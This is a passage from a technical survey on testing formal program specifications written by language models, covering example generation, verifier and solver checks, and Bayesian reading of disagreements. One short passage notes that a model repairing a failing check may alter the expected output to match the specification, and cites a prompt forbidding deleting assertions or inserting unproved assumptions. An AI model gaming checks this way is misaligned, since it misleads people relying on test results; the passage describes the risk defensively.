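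Thirteen of the 14 wrong examples were negative. Cunha and Macedo conclude that GPT-5 is worse at writing negative examples, though only for requirements that also seem ambiguous to people. The direction of the misreadings may be a simpler explanation. For "colleagues", ads and projects, GPT-5 interpreted the requirement as stricter than it is. Any situation that satisfies the stricter version also satisfies the reference, so its positive examples were right, but its negative examples were situations that the requirement allows. For components, it interpreted the requirement as looser than it is, and the positive example was wrong. With other requirements, most of the wrong examples might well be positive.

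### How many wrong specifications slipped through

To see what the examples could detect, Cunha and Macedo ran them against the students' wrong specifications, after grouping those that were logically equivalent.

| N | Requirements counted, of 43 | Wrong specifications | Undetected | Average share undetected per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 5,587 | 2,204 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 34 | 4,623 | 814 | 17.0% |
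| 3 | 36 | 4,395 | 525 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 35 | 5,129 | 446 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 35 | 4,816 | 348 | 6.4% |

The second and third pairs of examples helped a lot, but later pairs added little. If every new pair had caught 62% of the remaining errors, as the first pair did, five pairs would have left less than 1% undetected. In fact, 6.4% went undetected, which suggests that GPT-5's examples tend to miss the same few errors. Ten examples per requirement caught every wrong specification for only five requirements. An exhaustive search showed that two positive and two negative examples would usually be enough, but choosing those four requires knowing the errors beforehand.

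The method's true miss rates are probably higher than these. Cunha and Macedo counted a requirement only if all its examples were valid, which excluded eight of the 43 at N = 5. Syntax errors may explain some of these exclusions, but the rule would also exclude any requirement that GPT-5 misread the way it misread "colleagues". For such requirements, its examples could accept a wrong specification and reject a correct one. The set of requirements also changes from row to row, so small differences between rows mean little.

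The study's wrong specifications came from students learning Alloy. A language model's errors may be subtler, or may match the errors in its own examples, but the study has no data on either possibility.

The Alloy models were also small, and their requirements covered only structure, not how a system changes over time. Cunha and Macedo say that in their consulting work, real specifications have many more requirements but not necessarily more complex ones. If so, understanding each requirement may not be much harder in a real specification. But it would be harder to satisfy all the other requirements at the same time, which Claude Opus 4.1 already had trouble doing.

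### How often expected outputs are right

GPT-5 had an advantage in the Alloy study because the prompt fixed the verdict in advance, so it could build a situation to match. Examples for functions usually start from an input, and the language model then has to calculate the output without running code.

In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to write complete tests from English descriptions and traced each faulty test to its cause. On six benchmarks, the error was in the expected output for 80% to 91% of the faulty tests, and in the input for the rest. They then gave several models fixed inputs and asked only for the outputs. The somewhat larger GPT-4.1-mini gave the correct output about 80% of the time on HumanEval, 46% on the harder LiveCodeBench and 20% on ULT, a benchmark built to evaluate test generation. Its errors were spread widely across problems,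 so it got all the outputs right for only 27% of the HumanEval problems.

The Nexus system raised these figures to 94%, 57% and 23%. Four roles criticize the proposed outputs. The system then writes a candidate program from the description, runs it, and reconsiders any output that differs from the program's result. One role looks for problems at the edges of the input range, and another traces a plausible algorithm step by step. On a harder version of HumanEval, removing the edge-case role lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the tracing role lowered it by 7.0. Prompting a model to write out the calculation before the answer gives some of the same benefit with less computation.

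Newer models can still do badly if they are small. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, gave two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters the text of programming-contest problems and up to three worked examples. They checked the models' expected outputs only on inputs where several accepted solutions agreed. The models matched those solutions' outputs in 44% and 59% of cases on one set of problems, and in 28% and 50% on a fresh set.

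Liang and colleagues also looked at inputs on which one accepted solution ran normally but others crashed or gave a different answer. Two doctoral students judged a sample of 300 without knowing where the inputs came from. From these judgments, Liang and colleagues estimate that about 94% of such inputs broke the problem's rules and under 4% were valid. An example with a forbidden input is not a useful test, even if a trusted program supplies the output.

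Models tested in 2026 get most outputs right, even on hard problems. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a contest problem and a program that passed some official tests but failed others. The models had to write an input and expected output that would reveal the fault. On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, and 78.1% of the tests had both a valid input and the right output. Invalid inputs were therefore more common than wrong outputs for valid inputs, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found, perhaps partly because models looking for extreme cases are more likely to exceed the problem's stated limits.

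Results are more mixed for rules taken from working software. Ma and Eistv (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, wrote plain-language requirements for ten past bugs in a Java library and asked five openly available models for code that computes the expected result. Average accuracy ranged from 66% to 89%. All five models handled a time-zone rule perfectly, and none did well on a rule that picks a number type by counting digits. ChatGPT had rated the time-zone rule among the most ambiguous of the ten and a rule about whitespace as the clearest, yet the models kept getting the whitespace rule wrong. Ten bugs are too few to settle much, but they suggest that people can't identify the risky examples just by looking for vague wording.

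Language models still write faulty tests when they are shown the code. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reports 151 errors in tests that three older models wrote for HumanEval, of which 65% were failed assertions. About half the errors were in tests written from correct code, and the rest were in tests written from the English description. Like postconditions, tests written from faulty code tend to inherit its faults, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes.

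Small inputs are sensible because both the language model and a human reader can work out the answer. For some functions, the prompt can also fix the answer first and ask for an input that produces it, which gives the model the advantage GPT-5 had with Alloy. For example, writing a list whose last drop is at index 3 is easier than finding the last drop in an arbitrary list.

### Prompting for edge cases

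A correct example is useful only if it tests a case that the specification gets wrong. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, failing to expose the fault was a bigger problem than giving the wrong output. Only 63.8% of the tests had an input on which the faulty program and a correct one gave different answers, about 23 points below the share with a valid input. Wrong outputs accounted for a gap of about 8 points.

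The model that wrote correct examples most often was not the best at finding faults. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a valid input with the right output 92.5% of the time, but only 63.6% of its inputs could reveal the fault. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid input with the right output only 80.4% of the time, but nearly all of those tests exposed the fault. Both models had access to the faulty program and the information that it was faulty. A model working from the request alone has neither, so its examples probably reveal fewer faults.

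Testers have long chosen cases without looking at the code by dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, known as equivalence partitions, and taking cases from each group and from the boundaries between groups. *Evaluating Large Language Models for the Generation of Unit Tests* (2025) put this method into a prompt, with a worked example of how to find the groups and boundaries, but getting the model to identify them correctly was still one of the main difficulties. The prompt also included the code, so the study doesn't show how well the method works from a description alone.

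It helps to ask for the groups first, in words, and for the concrete examples afterwards. A person can then see at a glance which groups are missing. For the running task, the list might look like this:

| Scenario | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | [] | −1 |
| One element | [7] | −1 |
| Rising throughout | [1, 2, 3] | −1 |
| Only drop at the first possible place | [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | 1 |
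| Only drop at the end | [1, 2, 3, 0] | 3 |
| Several drops | [4, 1, 3, 2] | 3 |
| Falling throughout | [4, 3, 2, 1] | 3 |

Each example with output −1 exposes the too-strong formula. Changing the output of any other example to −1 and labeling the result a negative example exposes the too-weak formula.

For requirements about situations, the groups come from combining the categories in the domain. A person in the course system may or may not be a student, be a professor, or take a course, which gives eight cases. The formula that got the enrolment requirement backwards gives the wrong verdict in four of them, and "no professor takes a course" is wrong in two. A simple script can list the combinations, leaving only the verdicts to the language model. The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no category, so listing them all is practical only for small parts of a specification.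 A person also needs to check the cases where categories overlap carefully, because GPT-5 once ruled that a student could not work on a project because she was also a professor.

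## Running the checks against the specification

To run an example such as [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → 1, a tool substitutes its values for the variables in the specification and checks whether the result is true. Ordinary execution is often enough, but some specifications need a proof. A generated postcondition comes without values, so a solver has to look for an input and output that satisfy either the postcondition or the specification but not both.

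### Running an example as code

Take the too-weak formula from the running example, (descend_at(r, a) and largest(r, a)) or r = −1, and the negative example [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with output −1. A tool can run the example in four steps:

1. Test the precondition. The list has no duplicates, so the input is valid.
2. Substitute the list for a and −1 for r.
3. Evaluate the formula. descend_at(−1, a) is false, because an index has to be at least 1, but r = −1 is true, so the whole formula is true.
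4. Compare the result with the label. The specification accepts an output that the example says it should reject, so the two disagree.

The correct formula takes a little more work to check because it allows −1 only if no index i satisfies descend_at(i, a). For a list of five elements, a loop can try every i from 1 to 4. It finds the drop at index 1, so the formula is false and the example passes.

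Execution works when every quantified variable (the i in "for every i", the k in "there is a k") has a finite range. Its verdict is exact, so one well-chosen example can expose a small error. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes a postcondition for the average of two integers, where the average of 1 and 0 should be 0:

> a + b − 1 ≤ 2 · result ≤ a + b + 1

For a = 1 and b = 0, this also accepts 1, since 0 ≤ 2 ≤ 2. The postcondition accepted all five correct outputs in its tests and rejected 14 of the 15 wrong ones, so only one negative example revealed the mistake.

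### Using a verifier instead of execution

Languages like Dafny allow specifications that a computer can't run, for instance because a variable ranges over all integers. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposed testing these specifications with the verifier, an approach he calls symbolic testing. He replaces the method's body with a stub that sets the input and output to an example's values. The verifier then tries to prove that the postcondition holds for those values. Misu and colleagues later used the same kind of stub to grade Java specifications.

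Lahiri's main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists, and that is too weak. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the verifier proves that the specification accepts the correct output, [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool then replaces this output with up to five wrong ones, made by small changes such as dropping an element or adding a random number. If the verifier can't prove that the specification accepts a wrong output, the tool counts that output as rejected. The verifier still proves that the specification accepts the incomplete outputs [4] and [5], so the specification scores only 0.6 out of 1.

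Counting a failed proof as a rejection is risky, because a verifier can fail to prove something true. Lahiri tries wrong outputs only after the verifier has proved that the specification accepts all the right ones. The proofs differ in a single value, so he conjectures that a failure then strongly indicates that the specification really does reject the wrong output. It is safer to prove that the postcondition is false for the wrong output, when the verifier can do so.

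The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in Lahiri's dataset. On those, its scores mostly agreed with human reviewers' labels, but at least three specifications labeled "strong" turned out to be too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, required only that the result be no smaller than any difference, so any large enough number would satisfy it. In a few other cases, the error was in the test rather than the specification. One test, copied incorrectly, gave the cube of 5 as 25.

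Some of the unchecked specifications failed because the tool parsed Dafny crudely, but others failed because of a limit of testing by proof. To prove that 97 is prime, the verifier has to check every smaller number as a possible divisor, and it doesn't do this automatically. It also unfolds recursive definitions only to a limited depth, so it can fail to count the true values in a list, which takes one step per element. An ordinary program does either job with a short loop, so it makes sense to run a specification as code wherever possible.

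### Static tests in Dafny

Dafny can also check tests that look like ordinary ones. When a test calls a method, the verifier ignores the method's body and uses only its precondition and postcondition. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, use this to test specifications. For the running example, a test might be:

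> r := can_arrange([6, 0, 1, 2, 3]); assert r == 1;

The assertion verifies only if the postcondition forces r to be 1. Under the too-weak formula, r could also be −1, so the assertion fails and exposes the error. Lahiri's stub would miss this error with the same values, because it checks only whether the specification accepts 1. If several outputs are correct, the assertion must list them all.

These tests miss specifications that are too strong. The too-strong formula allows no output for [1, 2, 3], and anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier can prove both r == −1 and r == 7 after that call. Faria and colleagues therefore add statements that should fail, such as "assert r == 7" here, and treat a successful proof as an error. The same method tests a precondition. For example, a call to binary search with the unsorted list [2, 1] should not verify.

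| Test | Too-weak formula | Too-strong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stub: does the specification accept −1 for [1, 2, 3]? | misses | catches |
| Stub: does it reject −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]? | catches | misses |
| Static test: does it force 1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3]? | catches | misses |
| Static test that should fail: does it force 7 for [1, 2, 3]? | misses | catches |

Faria and colleagues gave language models 110 small Dafny programs with comments and tests, and asked for the specifications and everything else the proofs needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced versions that verified for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts. In a manual comparison, 106 of the 110 specifications were equivalent to an expert's. In the other four, three preconditions were too weak and one postcondition was too strong, and the ordinary tests had not exposed these errors. Given additional statements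 that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

The ordinary tests caught some errors that a proof of the program would have missed. In 7 of the 165 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the method body verified but the tests failed, because the postcondition was weak or missing. But the tests came with the dataset, and the models could see them while writing the specifications. The results therefore don't show how well tests written by a language model would work, especially if those tests contain wrong answers.

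Static tests also need more help than ordinary tests. The verifier may need the line "assert 10 % 2 == 0" to prove that 10 is not prime. More than half of the programs needed such hints, most often in the tests. So a static test may fail because a hint is missing.

### Trying a proof and then running the code

*Verus-SpecGym* combines proof and execution. It tests specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces, written for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Each problem has four kinds of test, shown here for the running task:

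| Kind of test | Example | The specification should |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [1, 2, 3] | accept |
| Invalid input | [2, 2] | reject |
| Valid input, right output | [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → 1 | accept |
| Valid input, wrong output | [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → −1 | reject |

Some of the tests are official Codeforces tests, and the others are "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. Codeforces had already decided which inputs were valid and which outputs were correct, so no language model had to judge them.

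The evaluator handles each test as follows:

1. It asks Verus to prove that the specification accepts the example, and separately that it rejects it.
2. If either proof succeeds, that is the verdict.
3. If neither does, it translates the specification into ordinary Rust code, with quantifiers as loops, and runs the code on the example.
4. If the code doesn't compile, crashes or takes too long, there is no verdict.

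A specification passes only if it gives the expected verdict on every test. Running the code was essential for postconditions. For the two best models, it settled a large fraction of the postcondition tests, more than proof alone did. Verus could prove more of the verdicts on valid inputs, perhaps because preconditions tend to be simpler.

The models worked as agents, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The tests that a specification should reject made a large difference to the results:

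| Model | Passed every test it should accept | Passed all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.1pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| gpt5.3-codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| opus4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three openly available models passed all four kinds of check for only 21.5% to 25.5% of the problems, and many of their specifications didn't compile. Of the gpt5.3-codex specifications that accepted everything they should have, about a quarter also accepted something they shouldn't have. This may be partly because the agents could run three sample tests while they worked, and the specification should accept all three.

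Having a model read the specification was not a good replacement for running it. When gpt5.3-codex judged 191 of its own incorrect specifications, all of which compiled, it approved 49 (25.7%). Problem difficulty does not fully explain the model's errors. It wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where its specification was wrong and each input had only one right output.

*AuXSpec* pairs each logical postcondition with an executable one. Once the two are proved to agree, any number of tests can run as code. The proof assistant Lean could derive the executable form automatically for 35.5% of the 3,037 problems in the dataset, and a language model wrote it for the rest. Attempts to prove agreement exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed their tests. In 19 of these, the error was in the logical postcondition, which the tests had never run. So if someone writes an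 executable version of a specification by hand, passing tests support only that version until it is proved to agree with the specification.

### Two queries for a solver

To compare a generated postcondition with the specification, let P be the specification's precondition, S its postcondition, and Q the postcondition that the language model wrote. There are two ways for S and Q to disagree, and a solver can search for each (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

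> Too-weak query: can P ∧ S ∧ ¬Q be satisfied?
>
> Too-strong query: can P ∧ Q ∧ ¬S be satisfied?

A solution to the too-weak query is a valid input with an output that the specification allows but the generated postcondition forbids. A solution to the too-strong query is an output that the generated postcondition allows but the specification forbids.

Suppose a model reads the running task and writes this Q:

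> if some element is smaller than its predecessor, the result is at least 1

This is correct, but it leaves out most of the task. Let S be the too-weak formula. For the too-weak query, the solver needs a list without duplicates and a number r that satisfy both of these conditions:

- S: r is the index of the last drop, or r = −1.
- ¬Q: the list contains a drop, and r is less than 1.

The index of a drop is always at least 1, so r can't be the index of a drop. That leaves r = −1, which S allows for any list. Any list without duplicates that contains a drop now satisfies the query. For example, [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with result −1 is a witness, meaning a concrete solution, though a solver might return the simpler [1, 0] with −1. If S is the correct formula, it allows −1 only for a list without a drop, so the query has no solution. A proof of this covers lists of every length, which no set of examples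 can do. The witness does not show whether S or Q is wrong, so somebody still has to compare it with the intended behavior.

The too-strong query has a solution even when the specification is correct. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] with result 4, Q holds because 4 is at least 1, but the correct formula rejects the result because there is no drop at index 4. This solution shows only that Q is incomplete. A narrow postcondition states one aspect of the task, so it will nearly always allow outputs that a good specification forbids.

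The too-strong query is still useful in two situations. If Q is meant to describe the whole behavior, a solution may show that the specification rejects a correct answer. If Q covers only one narrow requirement and the query has no solution, the specification allows everything that Q allows, so it requires no more than Q does and is probably too weak.

The too-strong formula passes the too-weak query for any correct narrow postcondition. But a solver can find its error without a generated postcondition by looking for a valid input, such as [1, 2, 3], for which no output satisfies S. This query is harder for a solver because it involves every possible output, and it finds only specifications that leave some valid input with no acceptable output.

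Both queries include the precondition P to avoid false alarms on invalid inputs. Suppose Q says that a result of −1 means each element is larger than the one before. For [2, 2], the correct formula allows −1 and Q forbids it. Without P, a query would report this disagreement even though the task excludes lists with duplicates. Dong and colleagues note that methods for comparing candidate programs often overlook preconditions, which can make their results unreliable.

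If P contradicts itself, as many of Houdini's preconditions do, neither query has a solution, so any specification passes. It helps to use the solver first to check that P can be satisfied, and to test P separately with valid and invalid inputs.

### Testing an unfinished specification

A solver can test a specification before it is complete. In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) have a language model write the main formula first, which may use helper predicates that exist only as English descriptions. The model then defines the helpers one at a time. After each step, a solver checks the specification against the user's examples, treating any helper that is still in English as an uninterpreted function, which can have any definition. If no definition would make the specification accept a positive example, the mistake must be in the part already written.

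Lee and Heo illustrate this with a contest problem about a grid containing walls. A bomb destroys every wall in its row and column, and the program must determine whether one bomb can destroy them all and, if so, where to put it. In the example, the grid is a single cell containing a wall, and the answer is "yes, at (1, 1)", so rows and columns are numbered from 1.

The main formula says that if the answer is yes, the position (x, y) must be valid and a bomb there must destroy every wall. Suppose the model defines "valid" for a grid of n rows and m columns by counting from 0, as programmers usually do:

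> 0 ≤ x < n and 0 ≤ y < m

Substituting the example gives 0 ≤ 1 < 1, which is false. The predicate for destroying every wall is not yet defined, but no definition could make the formula true, because the other half of the requirement is already false. The solver reports a contradiction, and the system returns the failing example to the model for another attempt.

If the solver finds a definition that works, the finished part may still be wrong, and the real definition may turn out to be different. Negative examples also catch fewer errors in an unfinished specification, because they count against it only if it would accept the wrong output under every possible definition of the missing parts.

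Lee and Heo tested the system with GPT-4.1-mini on 164 HumanEval problems and 127 harder ones from the APPS collection. They compared runs with three correct examples per problem to runs with none, where the solver checked only that the specification was neither contradictory nor trivially true. They counted a specification as good if it accepted all the right outputs and rejected more than half of the wrong ones. They made the wrong outputs by shuffling the right ones among the inputs.

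| Result | HumanEval, no examples | HumanEval, three examples | APPS, no examples | APPS, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 93 | 103 | 40 | 59 |
| Rejected a right output | 42 | 15 | 54 | 11 |
| Accepted too many wrong outputs | 24 | 42 | 25 | 51 |
| Both faults | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

For comparison, the older nl2postcond base prompt produced 86 good specifications on HumanEval and 24 on APPS with the same model.

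The three examples greatly reduced the number of overly strong specifications, but overly weak ones became more common. This makes sense, because all the examples were positive. Negative examples might have prevented some of the weak specifications, but this wasn't tested. The examples came from the benchmarks and had trustworthy answers. If a language model had written them, a wrong answer could have led the system toward a wrong specification.

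### When a run gives no verdict

A solver may run out of time or return "unknown". Neither result is evidence for or against the specification, so a tool should report these cases separately from passes and failures. Lee and Heo gave the solver 30 seconds per query and excluded tests that timed out from the scores. This avoids penalizing a correct specification for being hard to check, but it also means that some specifications were scored on fewer tests.

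Sometimes a check is inconclusive only because of how the specification is worded. *Eliciting Specifications* gives two specifications for run-length encoding, which stores "aaab" as three a's and one b. With the first, two of five positive examples passed and the other three came back unknown, but all five passed once the same requirements were reworded. Using smaller inputs or running the specification as code may also help.

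A proof can also fail because a language model wrote it badly. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a test case where the model had to prove that one list was a rearrangement of another. The model apparently applied a rule about rearrangements to the wrong part of the proof. A short program could have checked this by counting how often each value occurs in each list.

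An example's input may also violate the precondition. The specification then places no requirement on the output, so evaluating the postcondition gives a meaningless result, or may give no result at all. *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (2013) describes a search of positions −1 to 10 in a list of six elements. The postcondition refers to elements that don't exist, so it is neither true nor false. The paper strengthens the precondition to keep the search inside the list.

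Tools often hide this problem by supplying a value for an out-of-range index. In Python, a[−1] is the last element of the list, so without the condition 1 ≤ i, descend_at(0, a) would compare the first element with the last. Solvers usually give an array a value at every index, and can pick one that produces a disagreement. Testing the precondition before the postcondition prevents much of this confusion.

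Some generated checks don't parse, or use a function that doesn't exist. These provide no evidence until someone repairs them, and a language model can often do that from the error message. The repair should change only the notation. If the model is also told that its example disagreed with the specification, it may change the expected output to match. To prevent similar shortcuts, the repair prompt used by Faria and colleagues tells models not to delete test assertions or insert unproved assumptions.

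An example and a specification may represent the same data differently. One may use −1 for "no such index" where the other uses a special empty value, or one may count from 0 and the other from 1. When either order is acceptable, a list of shared elements may be [4, 5] in the example and [5, 4] in the program. These are only differences in format, but they look like disagreements about the intent.

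For *Verus-SpecGym*, a language model wrote a parser for each problem that turns the contest site's text into Rust values, and a printer that turns them back into text. The benchmark keeps a test only if this round trip reproduces the original text exactly, so the parser can't lose data unnoticed. But the round trip still succeeds if the parser swaps two fields and the printer swaps them back. Checking one or two converted examples by eye is therefore worthwhile before trusting a long list of disagreements.

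## What a disagreement and an agreement each show

A disagreement between a check and a specification can have three causes. The specification may be wrong, the check may be wrong, or the English text may be ambiguous, so that the specification follows one reading and the check another. The tools report all three in the same way, so somebody has to work out which one occurred.

### Finding the cause

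It is best to test the check first, then the text, and to change the specification last, because recalculating one example usually takes a minute or two, while a mistaken change to the specification affects every later proof.

In the running task, suppose the correct formula rejects the positive example [4, 1, 3, 2] → 1. The last drop is at index 3, so the example is wrong. If the too-weak formula accepts the negative example [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → −1, recalculating confirms that −1 is wrong. The task text is clear about when −1 is allowed, so the formula has to change. But both readings of Lahiri's request to remove duplicates fit its wording, so no calculation can decide between them, and the user has to say which she wants.

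When an example is hard to recalculate by hand, a second program can help. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) uses one to look for mismatches between Java code and its documentation. A language model writes tests from the documentation, and the tool runs them on the existing code. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the code, also from the documentation, and the tool runs the tests again. It reports a mismatch only if at least one test that failed on the old code passes on the new code, and no test goes from passing to failing. A test that fails on both versions is probably a bad test. A disputed example can be checked in the same way. A model writes a program from the English text, and if the program's output for the example's input differs from the output in the example, that is a reason to distrust the example.

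This catches slips in calculation, but it can miss a misreading, because the new program may be based on the same misreading as the example. It also doesn't show which side is wrong. A specification can be right when the text is wrong. Kiecker and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between code and documentation, in a method that checks whether a string starts with any of several prefixes. The documentation said that the check ignored case, but the code was case-sensitive. The developers resolved this by changing one word of the documentation.

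New checks on the same requirement help to separate the causes:

| | Slip in one check | Ambiguous text | Wrong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the expected answer | Gives a different answer | Gives either answer, depending on the reading | Gives the same answer |
| New checks for the same requirement | Mostly agree with the specification | Keep disagreeing, or divide between two readings | Keep disagreeing |
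| What the text supports | The specification | Both | The check |

Failures that cluster on one requirement are therefore unlikely to be slips, but they don't prove that the specification is wrong. They can also occur because the model repeatedly misread the requirement, as GPT-5 did with the word "colleagues" in the Alloy study by Cunha and Macedo. Only rereading the requirement with the specification's interpretation in mind can reveal such a misreading.

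Whether the positive or negative examples fail narrows down the cause. If all of a requirement's negative examples fail while its positive ones pass, either the specification is too weak or the model read the text too strictly. A correct specification for "colleagues" would have produced this pattern. If only the positive examples fail, either the specification is too strong or the model read the text too loosely.

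### Bayes' rule, with an illustration

Bayes' rule can estimate how likely it is that a specification is wrong once the checks have run. Let p be the probability that it was wrong beforehand. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong specifications with which the checks disagree, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of correct specifications with which they disagree. Then:

> P(wrong, given a disagreement) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))
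>
> P(wrong, given no disagreement) = (1 − d)·p / ((1 − d)·p + (1 − f)·(1 − p))

The following case is an illustration, not a measurement. Assume that 30% of specifications are wrong, and take the other two rates from the Alloy study with three positive and three negative examples per requirement. Those examples caught about 90% of the wrong specifications. In the first run, Cunha and Macedo found invalid examples for 7 of the 43 requirements, so at most 7 in 43 correct specifications (16%) would have raised a false alarm. For 1,000 specifications, this gives:

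| | Some check disagrees | All checks agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specifications | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Correct specifications | 114 | 586 | 700 |
| Total | 384 | 616 | 1,000 |

A disagreement raises the chance of a wrong specification from 30% to 270/384, or about 70%. Silence lowers it to 30/616, or about 5%.

The 16% false-alarm rate is an upper limit, because some of the invalid examples failed to parse, and a tool would report those as syntax errors. Wrong verdicts alone seem to have affected only three of the 43 requirements in that run, and using that as the false-alarm rate would raise the 70% to 85%. The 90% is probably too high, because it comes only from requirements whose six examples were all valid. It would be lower still if the same model had written both the checks and the specification, because they would share some errors.

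### How the starting rate changes the result

The same checks give very different results when more or fewer of the specifications are wrong to begin with:

| Wrong before checking | Wrong, given a disagreement | Wrong, given no disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 38% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 70% | 5% |
| 50% | 85% | 11% |
| 70% | 93% | 22% |

Most disagreements are false alarms if fewer than about 15% of the specifications are wrong. When most specifications are wrong, one that passes every check still has a substantial chance of being wrong.

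Published error rates cover most of this range. *DocPrism* (2025), which studies documentation rather than formal specifications, reports confirmed mismatches with the code in 211 of 1,991 documented methods (about 11%) and treats this as a lower bound. Amster and colleagues cite a manual review of the vericoding benchmark, which found about a tenth of the specifications too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the task. Together these make up 27%, close to the 30% assumed above. In their audit of CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in half of the specifications they checked.

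Specifications written by a language model had the highest rate of allowing more than one output for the same input. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) measured this in two collections of Dafny methods in *DafnyCert*. In the collection that people had labeled by hand, 51 of 218 specifications (23%) allowed more than one output. In the other, a language model had written one strong and one weak specification for each problem. Among that collection's files with a single method, 70% of the specifications labeled strong allowed more than one output. Somebody checking a model's first drafts should therefore give less weight to finding no disagreement than somebody checking specifications that experts have already reviewed.

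A disagreement may be only weak evidence of an error when errors are rare and false alarms are common. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) checks English specifications of old software against its code. A language model writes questions and takes the answers from the code. A second model call answers each question from the specification alone, and a third compares the two answers. On one company's mainframe system, professional analysts had separately flagged 43 of 872 requirements. Questions whose answers disagreed cited 33 of those 43 (77%), but also 374 of the other 829 (45%). The analysts had therefore flagged only 8% of the cited requirements, compared with 5% of all requirements. They didn't look for every error, so some of the 374 may also have been real errors, and the 45% is not a true false-alarm rate.

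Formal specifications avoid one source of these false alarms. On a public credit-card application, an expert found that only 1 of 120 reference answers was wrong, but 27 of the 120 verdicts on the initial specification were. Most of the wrong verdicts therefore came from answering from the English specification or comparing two English answers. When a program or solver evaluates a formal specification, neither step needs a language model.

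The same study shows that people can also disagree about whether a disagreement matters. Erata and colleagues gave five specialists 24 reported problems. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected 7, and the vote was tied on the other 2. The specialists all agreed on six of the seven problems about data and business rules, but they differed on how screens should behave because it was unclear whether the new system had to preserve the existing screen behavior.

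### Why a second alarm adds less than the first

Checks are not independent, because the same difficult sentence or calculation can cause errors in several of them, so Bayes' rule can't simply be applied again for each new batch. If two batches were independent, and the chance of a wrong specification started at 30%, it would rise to 93% if both batches disagreed with the specification and fall to 0.6% if both found no disagreement.

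The Alloy results are weak evidence that errors cluster. With 96% of the examples valid, independent errors would leave 0.96⁶, or 78%, of the six-example suites fully valid. In the study, 36 of 43 suites, or 84%, were fully valid. Clustering would explain the higher figure, because the same number of errors then spoils fewer suites, but with only 43 requirements the difference could also be chance. The repeated misreading of "colleagues" is much stronger evidence, since nine of the 14 wrong verdicts were on one requirement, which would hardly ever happen if they were scattered at random.

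When errors cluster, fewer correct specifications raise a false alarm, but a false alarm is more likely to recur in further checks. If the second batch always repeated the first, a second disagreement would leave the estimate at 70%. The true value lies between 70% and 93%, and without data on how often errors repeat, an estimate near 70% is safer. A check that tests a different part of the requirement, or reaches the answer in another way, adds more evidence than a rerun of the same prompt.

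### Testing the checks with mutants of the specification

Agreement between the checks and the specification is informative only if the checks would have caught an error. The Alloy study could measure this because it had thousands of wrong specifications, but someone with a new specification has none. They can create wrong versions by changing the specification in small ways, then run the checks on each changed version, or mutant, and count how many mutants at least one check catches.

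Here are five mutants of the correct formula for the running task. The first two examples are positive, the next two are negative, and the last check is a postcondition:

| Change to the formula | [1, 2, 4, 3, 5] → 3 | [1, 2, 3] → −1 | not [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] → −1 | not [4, 1, 3, 2] → 1 | r ≥ −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow −1 | – | – | killed | – | – |
| Never allow −1 | – | killed | – | – | – |
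| Drop largest(r, a) | – | – | – | killed | – |
| Ignore a drop at index 1 | – | – | killed | – | – |
| Look for rises instead of drops | killed | killed | – | – | – |

The two positive examples, which come from the task text, kill only two of the five mutants. Adding the two negative examples kills all five. The postcondition r ≥ −1 is true, but every mutant passes it too. A check that nothing fails gives no evidence about the specification, so passing it should not count as agreement. It is best to try a good variety of mutants before discarding a check, because without the last mutant, the first positive example would also have looked useless.

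The share of mutants killed can serve as the detection rate in Bayes' rule. With the 30% starting rate and the same false-alarm rate as before, the chance that the specification is wrong when no check fails drops to 5% if the checks detect 90% of errors, 17% if they detect 60%, and 29% if they detect 20%. A check that can never fail leaves the chance at 30%.

Some mutants are equivalent to the original. If descend_at used ≤ instead of <, the formula would give the same result on every valid input, because the lists contain no duplicates. No correct check can kill such a mutant, so the count should exclude it. A solver can often identify it with the same two queries that compare a generated postcondition with a specification. If neither query has a solution, the mutant is equivalent.

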